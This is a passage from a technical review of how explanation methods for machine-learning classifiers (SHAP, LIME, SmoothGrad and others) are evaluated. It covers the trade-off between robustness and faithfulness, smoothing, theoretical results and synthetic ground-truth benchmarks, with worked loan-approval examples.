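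The noisy rows, like LIME's artificial rows, can be implausible, such as one with 2.03 dependents. The classifier wasn't trained on such rows, so it may behave erratically on them. A poor robustness score could then reflect the noisy rows more than anything that would happen to a real applicant.

The other option is to use actual rows from the dataset. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defined a second version of their estimate that searches only the test rows within a distance ε of x. Piaggesi and colleagues used the nearest neighbors with the same predicted class. They took the largest difference in explanation among the K nearest neighbors and averaged it over all values of K from 1 to 20:

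score(x) = 1/20 · Σₖ₌₁²⁰ max d(φ(x), φ(x′)), over the K nearest neighbors x′

This gives closer neighbors more influence. Suppose the nearest neighbor's attribution differs by 0.1 and one other neighbor's differs by 0.5. The average is 0.48 if that other neighbor is the second nearest, but 0.12 if it is the twentieth. Piaggesi and colleagues report the result as a similarity, so higher values are better in their tables, whereas lower values are better for max-sensitivity as Yeh and colleagues define it.

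Real neighbors are plausible because they are actual applicants, but the evaluator cannot control how far away they are. In a sparse part of the data, the twentieth-nearest applicant may be very different, and the classifier may have good reason to treat the two differently. If the evaluator instead uses only neighbors within a fixed radius, an unusual applicant may have none. Results from real neighbors cannot replace results from added noise, or the reverse, because the methods test different things. Adding noise shows whether a small measurement error would change the explanation, while comparing real neighbors shows whether similar people would receive similar explanations, which is closer to what a declined applicant might complain about.

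Some studies go well beyond small changes. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes one that tested SHAP's stability by adding Gaussian noise, randomly shuffling values and inserting medians. A shuffled value can come from a very different applicant, so shuffling tests resistance to corrupted data more than robustness in the usual sense.

#### What "small" means for categorical columns

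Some features, such as whether someone rents or owns a home, can't change slightly. In the loan example every feature is 0 or 1, so the smallest possible change to the applicant flips one of them, and flipping debts moves the output from 0.9 to 0.2. Researchers therefore need a substitute for small changes, and the sources offer three.

Agarwal and colleagues say they replace the values in binary columns with random draws that equal 1 with probability 0.03, aiming to change only a small fraction of the samples. Taken literally, this would turn about 97 percent of existing 1s into 0s. Flipping each value with probability 0.03 would fit their aim, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code to see which procedure they used.

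Even when flips are rare, many neighbors will contain at least one if the dataset has many categorical columns. Piaggesi and colleagues encode the German credit dataset in 61 columns, 54 of which come from one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column of ones and zeros. With a flip probability of 0.03, about 81 percent of neighbors would have at least one of these columns flipped. Flipping a single column in a one-hot group also creates an impossible applicant, such as one with two housing statuses or none.

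Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead compare explanations only between observed rows. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with categorical features, they considered continuous changes meaningless and used about 600 test rows. This guarantees valid categories, but a small radius can rule out any change in them. If columns are coded 0 and 1, rows that differ in any category are at least 1 apart, so a radius of 0.1 admits only rows with identical categories.

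Piaggesi and colleagues count *how many* columns differ. With m columns in total, h of them categorical, their distance between two inputs is

d(x, x′) = (m − h)/m · d_cos + h/m · d_Ham

where d_cos is the cosine distance between the numerical parts and d_Ham is the share of categorical columns that differ. In the German credit data, moving from one category to another changes two one-hot columns and adds 2/61, or about 0.03, to the distance. Every such switch costs the same, whether it concerns the purpose of the loan or a history of missed payments. The numerical part has a weight of only 7/61, and cosine distance ignores overall size, so an applicant with exactly double another's numerical values is at distance zero on that part. Neighbors under this definition may not look like neighbors to a loan officer.

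### What a constant attribution scores

A method could divide the 0.8 in the example equally and return (0.267, 0.267, 0.267) for every applicant. Because its attribution never changes, its local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity, average sensitivity and relative stability are all exactly 0, the best possible score. Yeh and colleagues observe that a constant explanation minimizes sensitivity and call it vacuous. Measures of faithfulness vary a good deal in how clearly they would reveal this flaw.

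| Measure | Good | Ablation | Shapley values | Linear fit | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted R-squared | High | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness estimate | High | 1 | 0.992 | 0.997 | Undefined |
| Faithfulness correlation (pairs) | High | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.936 | Undefined |
| Comprehensiveness (top feature) | High | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Sufficiency (top feature) | Low | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
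| AOPC | High | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.325 to 0.575 |
| Infidelity (one feature at a time) | Low | 0 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| Infidelity (all features together) | Low | 0.16 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Rank correlation of distances | High | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.21 | Undefined |

For the R-squared row, each attribution supplies the coefficients of a surrogate model with the best possible intercept, and the data rows are weighted as in the linear fit. The constant attribution still accounts for more than half of the variation because two of its three coefficients at least have the right sign.

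The correlations are undefined because a list of equal numbers has no variance. If software drops these cases from the average, it hides the failure. Changing the numbers slightly makes the correlation defined. The list (0.268, 0.267, 0.266), returned for every applicant, is just as robust and just as uninformative about sizes, but its correlation with the single-feature drops is 0.97.

The constant's scores on measures that remove features in order depend on how the software breaks ties. If the software takes tied columns from left to right and debts come first, the constant matches the other methods exactly, but if it starts from the right, the constant gets the worst possible scores. Averaging over random tie-breaks would give an AOPC of 0.467, the same as for any random order.

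Infidelity detects the constant explanation, which gives every applicant the same list of importances, when features are removed one at a time. When all features are removed together, only the total matters, and the constant explanation gets a perfect score, though not for other applicants. For someone with high debts, a long employment history and an online application, the same list predicts a total drop of 0.53 instead of 0.3, and its infidelity is 0.054. The second meaning of sufficiency, under which cases with the same explanation should have the same prediction, is less strict. If the bank approves 90 percent of applicants, two random applicants receive the same decision 82 percent of the time, so the constant explanation scores 0.82.

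A constant list with *unequal* numbers is harder to detect. Suppose a method gives everyone the Shapley values of the original applicant, (0.5, 0.3, 0). Among online applicants, its faithfulness estimate is 0.99 for those with both problems, 0.80 for those with only high debts, and 0.11 for those with only a short employment history. If most declined applicants have high debts, the average faithfulness could look good, and robustness would be perfect. Reporting faithfulness separately for each group would reveal the failure.

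A constant attribution can also be entirely correct. For example, the slopes of a linear classifier are the same for every input, and as an explanation they have zero infidelity and perfect robustness. The rank correlation of distances is still undefined for them, because all the attributions are identical while the predictions differ.

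## Mathematical results on the two criteria

For a differentiable model, an attribution made of slopes can be both perfectly faithful and perfectly robust only if the model is linear. A perfectly faithful attribution equals the model's slopes at every input, and if it is also perfectly robust, it never changes, so the slopes must be constant. Most classifiers are not linear, so the practical question is how much faithfulness an explanation loses as it becomes more robust.

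### Contributions can change when slopes do not

Even a linear model can get a poor robustness score if the attribution reports contributions. Let f = 2x + y, where both features have an average of zero, and compare the inputs (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). The slopes are (2, 1) at both inputs, but the exact SHAP values are (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is

(0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.05 = −0.6

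on a scale from −1 to 1. By this measure the two explanations are closer to opposite than to identical, yet both are correct. The feature x raises the output above its average at the first input and lowers it at the second.

Moving the inputs closer together does not raise the cosine similarity of their attributions, because cosine similarity ignores size. The inputs (0.001, 0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) also give −0.6. But the Euclidean distance between the attributions falls from 0.4 to 0.004, so the closer pair would count as almost the same under max-sensitivity. Because the robustness score that Piaggesi and colleagues use is based on cosine similarity, it can penalize SHAP for correct attributions near the average of the data, where contributions are small and easily change sign.

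### Robustness inherited from the model

*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations. If the model is robust, its explanations are robust without any loss of faithfulness.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived limits on how much explanations can change with the input for methods that remove features, including SHAP, LIME and ablation. They assume that the model is *Lipschitz*, meaning that its output never changes by more than some constant L times the distance between two inputs. Replacing some features with baseline values, or averaging over background rows, cannot make the output more sensitive than this. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most 2L times the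 distance. The whole list of d Shapley values changes by at most 2L√d times the distance, which rules out sudden jumps. The limit is loose for f = 2x + y, where it is about 6.3 times the distance but the SHAP values in the example changed by only 2 times the distance.

Conditional Shapley values have a weaker guarantee because the likely values of the missing features also change with the input. Lin and colleagues replace L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the output and M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change. M is zero for independent features. For two standardized, normally distributed features, their formula gives an M of about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 5 at 0.99. If the output is a probability, B is 1, so the constant increases by about 3 and 10 respectively. Conditional explanations can therefore be fragile on tables with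 strongly correlated columns, even if the classifier is smooth.

Tree ensembles are not Lipschitz, because their output jumps at a split however close together the inputs on either side are. The theory in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) requires the Lipschitz condition to hold only with high probability for pairs of nearby inputs. A tree ensemble could meet this weaker condition if few such pairs fall on opposite sides of a large jump, but someone would have to check this for each ensemble.

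### The price of smoothing

If a model is not robust, a common remedy is to average its explanations over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting slopes. The function f = sin x shows what this costs. Its slope is cos x, and the average slope between x − w and x + w is

[sin(x + w) − sin(x − w)] / 2w = s · cos x, where s = sin(w)/w

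Smoothing therefore multiplies every slope by s. Sensitivity falls to s times its original value, and the mean squared error over a full cycle rises to (1 − s)²/2.

| Half-width w | Remaining sensitivity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.149 |
| π | 0 | 0.5 |

A little smoothing barely reduces faithfulness here. With w = π, the window covers a full cycle and the explanation is zero everywhere, which is perfectly robust but useless. Even wider windows can be worse on both criteria. With w = 4.5, s is −0.22, so every slope has the wrong sign, the error is 0.74, and some sensitivity returns.

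Tan and Tian proved that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and reported supporting experiments on six explanation methods. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues describe a similar loss of faithfulness for image networks, which they call an "explanation gap", in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025).

Smoothing can make an explanation less robust. The slope of eˣ is eˣ, and averaging it over normally distributed noise in x with standard deviation δ multiplies it by exp(δ²/2). With δ = 1, the slopes and the differences between them grow by 65 percent, so the explanation becomes less faithful and less robust. Tan and Tian proved that combining a non-robust model with a *kernel*, a function that sets the weights for averaging, gives strictly more robust explanations. Their result must depend on conditions that the exponential function does not meet, perhaps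 a limit on the model's steepness.

### When smoothing improves both

Smoothing can also make an explanation *more* faithful if the faithfulness measure uses large changes to the input. Consider f = x + 0.01 sin(20πx), a straight line with a small ripple that repeats every 0.1. Its slope swings between 0.37 and 1.63. Averaging the slope over one full ripple gives 1 everywhere, so the smoothed explanation is perfectly robust.

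This average has a mean squared error of 0.197 as a description of the slope at a single point, while the original slope has none. When predicting how far the output falls as x falls by 1, however, the average has no error and the original slope has a mean squared error of 0.197, because the ripple cancels over that distance and the true drop is exactly 1.

This difference largely explains why two sets of published results seem to conflict. Yeh and colleagues, whose infidelity measure uses large changes, proved that smoothing can improve both criteria. Tan and Tian found a trade-off between the criteria. Their measure is equivalent to matching the slope at each point if the noise is Gaussian and the distance Euclidean, according to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024).

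Yeh and colleagues proved two theorems about smoothing. Under the first, the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanations in the neighborhood. The second limits infidelity:

INFD(smoothed) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD in the neighborhood

C₁ is small if the model responds similarly to a given change at nearby inputs, but the explanations for those inputs have large errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if the errors of neighboring explanations have different signs and cancel out. In the ripple example both constants are zero, so the theorem guarantees perfect faithfulness after smoothing. If C₁ is 0.04, smoothing is guaranteed to reduce infidelity below the neighborhood average when C₂ is less than 0.6, and if C₁ is 0.16, the same guarantee requires C₂ to be less than 0.2.

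The printed theorem allows C₁ up to 0.71, but the bound is meaningful only when C₁ is below 0.25, because the denominator is zero at 0.25 and negative above it. For the exact slopes of sin x and very small changes, C₁ is 1, which is outside this range, so the theorem does not contradict the trade-off in the table.

Neither theorem requires a differentiable model, so both can apply to tree ensembles, but their conditions are hard to verify. C₁ and C₂ are the worst values over all inputs, so a single region with bad values can make the guarantee useless.

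The supporting experiments used images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient reduced its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15 while infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94. Too much smoothing made infidelity rise again.

Yeh and colleagues also proved that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be high at some nearby input. Variation that comes from the explanation method rather than the model therefore harms both faithfulness and robustness, and removing it need not trade one for the other.

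### Optimizing a mixture of properties

Tadesse and colleagues let the user choose the trade-off directly. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), assigns a loss to each desired property and finds the attributions that minimize a weighted sum of the losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared distance between the attribution and the model's slopes. The robustness loss sums the squared differences between the attributions for pairs of inputs, with more weight on similar pairs. Two further losses penalize giving similar features different scores ("smoothness") and giving large scores in general ("complexity").

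For sin x, with only the first two losses and equal weight on all pairs of inputs, the best explanation is a · cos x, where

a = λ_F / (λ_F + 2λ_R)

and λ_F and λ_R are the weights on faithfulness and robustness. Equal weights give a = ⅓, so the explanation reports only a third of the true slope. The user controls the balance, but an equal weighting may sacrifice more faithfulness than the user expects.

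If all the inputs are available in advance, POE solves a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem. If requests arrive one at a time, it uses Gaussian process regression, which estimates a smooth function from noisy observations, in this case the model's slopes. Tadesse and colleagues proved that the result approaches the optimal explanation as more inputs are observed and the assumptions about the average attribution become less restrictive.

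In the paper's main experiments, on simple functions of three features, POE was the only method that covered the full range of optimal trade-offs for most functions. SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes got worse on both criteria as their neighborhoods grew. This happened with the exponential function, as expected for SmoothGrad from the calculation above. For the cubic function x³, a wider neighborhood reduced SmoothGrad's faithfulness without affecting its robustness. The slope is 3x² and its average under noise is 3x² + 3δ², so smoothing adds the same amount to every explanation and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

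Tadesse and colleagues claim that no explanation can maximize all four properties unless the model is linear. This is true for differentiable models, but linearity is not sufficient. For example, the linear function 2x + y has slopes (2, 1), which give a non-zero complexity loss and, if the two features count as similar, a non-zero smoothness loss. Only a constant function allows zero loss on all four properties.

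The claim fails for tree ensembles, which are flat almost everywhere. An attribution of zero for every feature then has zero loss on all four properties, because the jumps have zero volume and add nothing to the faithfulness integral. POE also assumes access to the model's slopes, which are zero almost everywhere for trees. One of its alternative faithfulness losses avoids slopes by comparing f(x) with the sum of each feature's value times its score. This works for trees, but it provides only one equation per input. For 2x + y at (0.1, 0.1), the scores (3, 0) and (0, 3) match the output exactly, as do the true slopes (2, 1).

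### Jumps in tree-based models

Suppose a decision tree predicts a default risk of 0.6 for incomes below $40,000 and 0.2 for higher incomes. An explanation that measures importance by the slope of the prediction misses this effect, because the slope is zero on both sides of the threshold. The explanation is still perfectly robust for almost every applicant, since a small enough change in income leaves the slope at zero. The same is true of any decision tree.

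Contributions do show the effect of income, but they jump at the threshold. With a baseline income of $60,000, the contribution of income is 0.4 for an applicant earning $39,990 and zero for one earning $40,010. Any method that satisfies local accuracy, the summing property of Shapley values, must produce such a jump. If the prediction jumps by J, the sum of the contributions must also jump by J, so the Euclidean distance between the two lists of contributions is at least J/√d, where d is the number of features. For a jump of 0.4 and 20 features, max-sensitivity near the threshold is at least about 0.09, even for applicants whose incomes differ by a cent. A lower value would be evidence that the contributions did not account for the whole jump.

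Averaging the contributions over incomes within $5,000 of each applicant's own would remove the jump. For income changes of up to $1,000, max-sensitivity would fall from 0.4 to 0.04. But the applicants earning $39,990 and $40,010 would both see a contribution of about 0.2, which is wrong by 0.2 for each. The declined applicant would see only half the effect of the income rule.

The order of averaging and taking slopes matters for the tree, although it doesn't for a smooth model. Averaging the tree's slopes gives zero, because each slope is zero. Averaging its outputs over the same window and then taking the slope gives −0.04 per $1,000 for incomes near the threshold. This favors smoothing a tree ensemble's outputs with a kernel before taking slopes, although the slopes then describe the smoothed model.

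### How LIME's settings can hide a feature

Depending on its settings, LIME can miss a real effect even when the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, applied a simplified version of LIME to f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight more features that the model ignores. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the others. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero, although the model depends on x₂ as strongly as on x₁.

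LIME's bins can give a feature a coefficient of zero even when a linear model uses that feature. This happens when the weighted average of the feature is the same inside the input's bin as outside it. Suppose a column is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input's value is 0.432. Its quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.674, with a midpoint of 0.337. LIME weights the artificial rows by their closeness to the input, which moves their center to 0.432/(1 + ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At ν = 0.53 this center is also 0.337, so the averages inside and outside the bin are equal and the coefficient is zero.

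A value has such a critical width only if it lies in one of the two middle bins and is farther from the mean than the bin's midpoint. About 24 percent of the values in a normally distributed column meet this condition, and their critical width is always less than one standard deviation.

The proof assumes a linear model, normally distributed artificial rows with the same spread in every column, weights based on exact distances, and no penalty on the coefficients. It therefore does not cover tree ensembles, which are not linear, or LIME's default weights, which depend only on bins.

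In their later analysis of the default version, Garreau and von Luxburg assume only that the model is bounded, that there is no penalty, and that the input lies within the range of the bins. Tree ensembles are bounded. For linear models, the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients, but the number of bins can make a feature's coefficient zero even when the model depends on that feature. Suppose f = x, with x spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the input is x = 1. With four bins, the average of x is 2.5 inside the input's bin and −0.83 outside it, so the coefficient is 3.33. With five bins, the input is in the central bin and both averages are zero, so the coefficient is zero.

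Garreau and von Luxburg regard this cancellation as a flaw because a meaningful feature disappears. They are right if the reader takes the coefficient to be a slope. If the reader takes it to be a contribution, a value near zero is reasonable for an input near the average, and the exact SHAP value is only 1.

The loss of robustness is harder to defend. With four bins, moving x from just below 0 to just above 0 changes the coefficient from −3.33 to 3.33, although the model is a straight line. Explanations of a robust model can therefore fail to be robust if the explanation method introduces jumps.

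The bins cause a different problem with trees. Suppose the model outputs 1 if x is above 2.5 and 0 otherwise, and LIME again uses four bins. Inputs at 2.4 and 2.6 share a bin, so both receive a coefficient of 0.17, even though the model outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Between 4.9 and 5.1, the output does not change, but the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.83.

In the default version, the kernel width matters again when the model is non-linear. For a kernel regressor trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing the width could reverse the sign of a coefficient. They recommend large widths and consider the default width satisfactory.

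Their guarantee that LIME's coefficients will be close to the theoretical values is conservative. For ten columns, four bins and outputs between 0 and 1, it requires more than 10¹⁶ artificial rows, but in their experiments the default of 5,000 was enough for the average results to match the theory closely.

### Impossibility theorems for SHAP

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether a user can infer a model's behavior near an input from the attribution for that input. Their theorems cover methods that are *complete* and *linear*. Completeness is the summing property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would receive from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which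 averages slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

Suppose a user knows the SHAP value of income and wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any decision rule based on the SHAP value, the worst-case probability of a correct answer when the output rises plus the worst-case probability when it falls is at most 1. Flipping a coin achieves the same total. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output depends on income at all near the current income.

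The proof fixes the model's behavior near the input and then changes the model elsewhere so that the SHAP value equals any chosen number. It has two main assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline data must lie outside the neighborhood of interest. Second, the set of possible models must include functions with the chosen behavior near the input and two connected linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size, which compute piecewise linear functions, satisfy the second assumption.

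Tree ensembles do not satisfy the second assumption because their outputs are piecewise constant, but the same failure can easily occur with two small trees. Suppose both trees give an approval score of 0.3 for incomes below $45,000 and 0.5 for incomes between $45,000 and $55,000. Above $55,000, the first tree gives 0.7 and the second gives 0.1. For an applicant earning $50,000 and a baseline income of $30,000, the SHAP value of income is 0.2 in both trees. If the applicant's income rose to $60,000, the score would rise by 0.2 in the first tree and fall by 0.4 in the second.

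Both SHAP values are correct as contributions, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of how a higher income would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that slopes, unlike SHAP values, can reliably detect whether a sufficiently small change affects the output. This is little help for trees, because sufficiently small changes almost never affect their output.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the set, so it does not imply that SHAP is no better than chance for a typical model. To study average performance, Bilodeau and colleagues considered the functions f = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the SHAP value and the slope have different signs 25 to 50 percent of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the SHAP value is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a −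 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 percent of the time.

The result is less general than the printed proposition suggests, because the proposition restricts only the baseline average of xⁿ. For n = 2, a single baseline value of 0.8 meets that condition, but the signs then differ only when a is between 0.50 and 0.56, which happens about 2 percent of the time. SHAP is much more informative about local behavior when the baseline is close to the input.

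Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks, using changes of up to 10 percent of each feature's range. SHAP was close to random guessing at finding the direction of a feature's effect and at detecting whether that effect was substantial. On simple tabular data, slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. The experiments did not include tree ensembles, so they don't show how often SHAP misleads users of those models.

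As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model many times. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, a bank can keep the other features fixed and compute the score at a range of incomes. This method doesn't use slopes and works equally well for trees and neural networks.

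## Tests on models with known explanations

A direct way to check an explanation method is to build a classifier that works in a known way, treat it as a black box, and compare the method's attributions with the classifier's known workings. Guidotti (2020) proposed such tests in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* because surrogate fidelity measures only how well an explainer reproduces the classifier's decisions.

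Even when a classifier's formula is known, researchers must still choose what counts as the true attribution, and that choice can decide which method scores best. In the earlier example of f = 2x + y, if a researcher treats the slopes as the true attribution and scores methods by cosine similarity, the exact SHAP values at (−0.1, 0.1) score only −0.6.

### Slopes at the decision boundary

Guidotti's framework, SENECA, generates classifiers from random formulas. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes how to derive a true attribution from a polynomial by finding the point on the decision boundary closest to the input and taking the polynomial's derivative there. Suppose a classifier approves applicants when x² + y is above 1. For the input (0.7, 0.95), the closest boundary point is (0.5, 0.75), where the derivative is (1, 1). The derivative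 at the input itself is (1.4, 1), so even a method that returned it exactly would not perfectly match the true attribution.

Piaggesi and colleagues used SENECA to test their surrogate, ILLUME, against LIME, KernelSHAP and a global logistic regression. They generated five classifiers for each number of features and explained 2,048 inputs per classifier. They scored each explanation by its cosine similarity to the true attribution.

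| Features | ILLUME | Logistic regression | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 informative | 0.588 | 0.275 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| 8 informative | 0.476 | 0.217 | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| 16 informative | 0.181 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 16 informative, 16 irrelevant | 0.133 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 16 informative, 48 irrelevant | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

ILLUME scored highest with up to 32 features, but every method did poorly with 64. A similarity of 0.077 is an angle of about 86 degrees, and attributions in random directions would average 90. LIME's score fell 76 percent when the number of informative features rose from 4 to 16, compared with 47 percent when irrelevant features raised the total from 16 to 64.

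The results also support Guidotti's objection to surrogate fidelity. When the number of features rose from 8 to 16, the share of the classifier's decisions that ILLUME reproduced barely changed, from 79.9 to 78.6 percent, but its similarity to the true attribution fell from 0.476 to 0.181.

SHAP's low scores are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because SHAP values are contributions and the correct explanations in this test are slopes. For a linear classifier with features distributed symmetrically around zero, exact SHAP values would have an average similarity of zero to the slopes, since reversing the sign of every feature reverses every contribution but leaves the slopes unchanged. The logistic regression has the same disadvantage, because Piaggesi and colleagues multiplied its coefficients by the feature values. They did not do this for ILLUME, so its attributions are closer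 to slopes.

This mismatch does not fully explain the scores. The logistic regression reproduced only 78.3 percent of the decisions with four features, which suggests that the boundaries were curved in the original features, although Piaggesi and colleagues call the classifiers linear. Sampling error may also have contributed to the drop in SHAP's score from 0.30 to 0.35 with few features to 0.03 with more. With its default number of evaluations, KernelSHAP can cover all 256 coalitions of 8 features, but only about 3 percent of the 65,536 coalitions of 16 features.

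### How other definitions change the ranking

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also used a truth close to a slope. They divided the range of each feature into 100 steps and defined its true importance as the change in output when its value falls by one step. Their classifier was a neural network with three inputs, trained to predict whether

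0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The score was the overlap between the true and estimated shares of importance, where 1 is a perfect match. The plain gradient scored 0.980, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560. The gradient's high score is unsurprising, because the change over such a small step is almost the same as the gradient.

A feature's contribution to the formula's value can differ greatly from its share of the slope. At the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), the first sine curve is nearly flat, so x₁ accounts for only 19 percent of the total slope. But x₁ accounts for 75 percent of the rise in the formula's value from a baseline of zero. Exact contributions would therefore overlap with the slopes by only 0.44.

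Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explainers on models that are sums of separate functions, such as F = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). They scored the explanations against each feature's true contribution, which is the value of its own function. They argue that regression coefficients are an inappropriate ground truth for LIME and SHAP, and they converted the output of both methods to contributions before scoring. For LIME, this meant undoing the rescaling of the columns and multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value.

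This choice favors SHAP. In such a model, replacing x₁ with background values lowers the average output by f₁(x₁) minus the average of f₁, whichever other features are present. The marginal SHAP value is this difference, and Carmichael and Scheirer added the average back before scoring. Near-perfect results for SHAP therefore confirm that the software works, but they don't show that a contribution is what a user needs.

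Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, defined a feature's true importance as the size of the slope multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. The tests used 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were irrelevant, and compared feature rankings.

| Test | True attribution | Score | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piaggesi and colleagues, 4 features | Slope at the boundary | Cosine similarity | 0.420 | 0.303 |
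| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Effect of one small step | Overlap of shares | 0.560 | 0.601 |
| Katakam, linear rule | Slope × distance from average | Rank correlation | 0.696 | 0.642 |
| Katakam, rule with interactions | Slope × distance from average | Rank correlation | 0.230 | 0.466 |
| Carmichael and Scheirer, additive neural network on COMPAS | Contribution | Cosine similarity | 0.938 | 0.999 |
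| Carmichael and Scheirer, smooth additive curves on COMPAS | Contribution | Cosine similarity | 0.219 | 1.000 |

The two COMPAS tests use the same data and the same definition of the truth, yet LIME's score ranges from 0.219 to 0.938 depending on the type of model. A single ranking of LIME and SHAP would hide both this variation and the effect of how the truth is defined.

Carmichael and Scheirer also tested 2,000 synthetic models, many with interactions. SHAP came closest to the truth overall, and every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. When features interact, the scoring procedure compares only their total contribution with the true total. For the loan applicant with high debts and a short employment history, this total is 0.8. The Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.3 would pass, but so would 0 for debts and 0.8 for employment history. The procedure doesn't require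 a correct way to divide the shared 0.4, but it also can't detect a bad division.

### Correlated features

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues created XAI-Bench to study how explanation methods perform as features become more correlated. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), they drew features from a normal distribution in which every pair has the same correlation ρ, and computed labels from a known formula. Because they knew the distribution, they could calculate exact conditional Shapley values, which are otherwise very hard to estimate.

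In XAI-Bench's linear datasets, the first feature has a weight of zero, but its conditional Shapley value can still be nonzero. With two features, the model is f = x₂. For an input of (1, 1), the conditional Shapley values are ρ/2 for the unused feature and 1 − ρ/2 for the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.99 these are 0.495 and 0.505, while the marginal values are 0 and 1. Using conditional values as the ground truth favors SHAPR, which estimates them, over ordinary SHAP. Liu and colleagues consider the marginal version more appropriate for explaining why a model denied a loan, and XAI-Bench offers both.

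The tested model was a neural network trained on data with ρ = 0.5, where the labels were a sum of non-linear functions of the features. In the table, MAPLE is a local linear surrogate, and L2X selects the features most informative about the output.

| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Faithfulness estimate | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.036 |
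| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Random numbers | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.114 |

L2X's explanations were no closer to the exact Shapley values than random numbers were, but L2X had the second-best infidelity of the methods shown. A study that reported only infidelity would have ranked it above SHAP and LIME.

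As correlation increased, most methods scored lower on the faithfulness estimate. On the linear dataset, most scored above 0.9 with independent features, but at ρ = 0.99 LIME's score fell by as much as 90 percent. Part of this decline may come from how XAI-Bench measures faithfulness. It replaces a removed feature with values that are likely given the other features. If two features have a correlation of 0.99 and both equal 1, the expected replacement value is 0.99, so removing one hardly changes the output. The measure then captures what a feature adds beyond its near-duplicates, which LIME is not designed to estimate. The network may also have split the weight between near-identical columns differently from the formula, since many splits predict the labels equally well.

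Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) reran XAI-Bench with five methods and found that feature correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. Quality also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME, which agrees with the SENECA results. They recommend repeating such tests with several random seeds. They also found exact methods infeasible beyond ten features, and many real tables have more, so this kind of ground truth is available only for fairly small problems.

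### When the classifier has not learned the intended rule

Many of these tests train a classifier on labels generated by a known rule, then use that rule as the ground truth for scoring explanations of the classifier. If the classifier learns a different rule, a faithful explanation will get a poor score. *The Blame Problem* illustrates this with a neural network whose decision boundary does not match the supposedly true importance scores.

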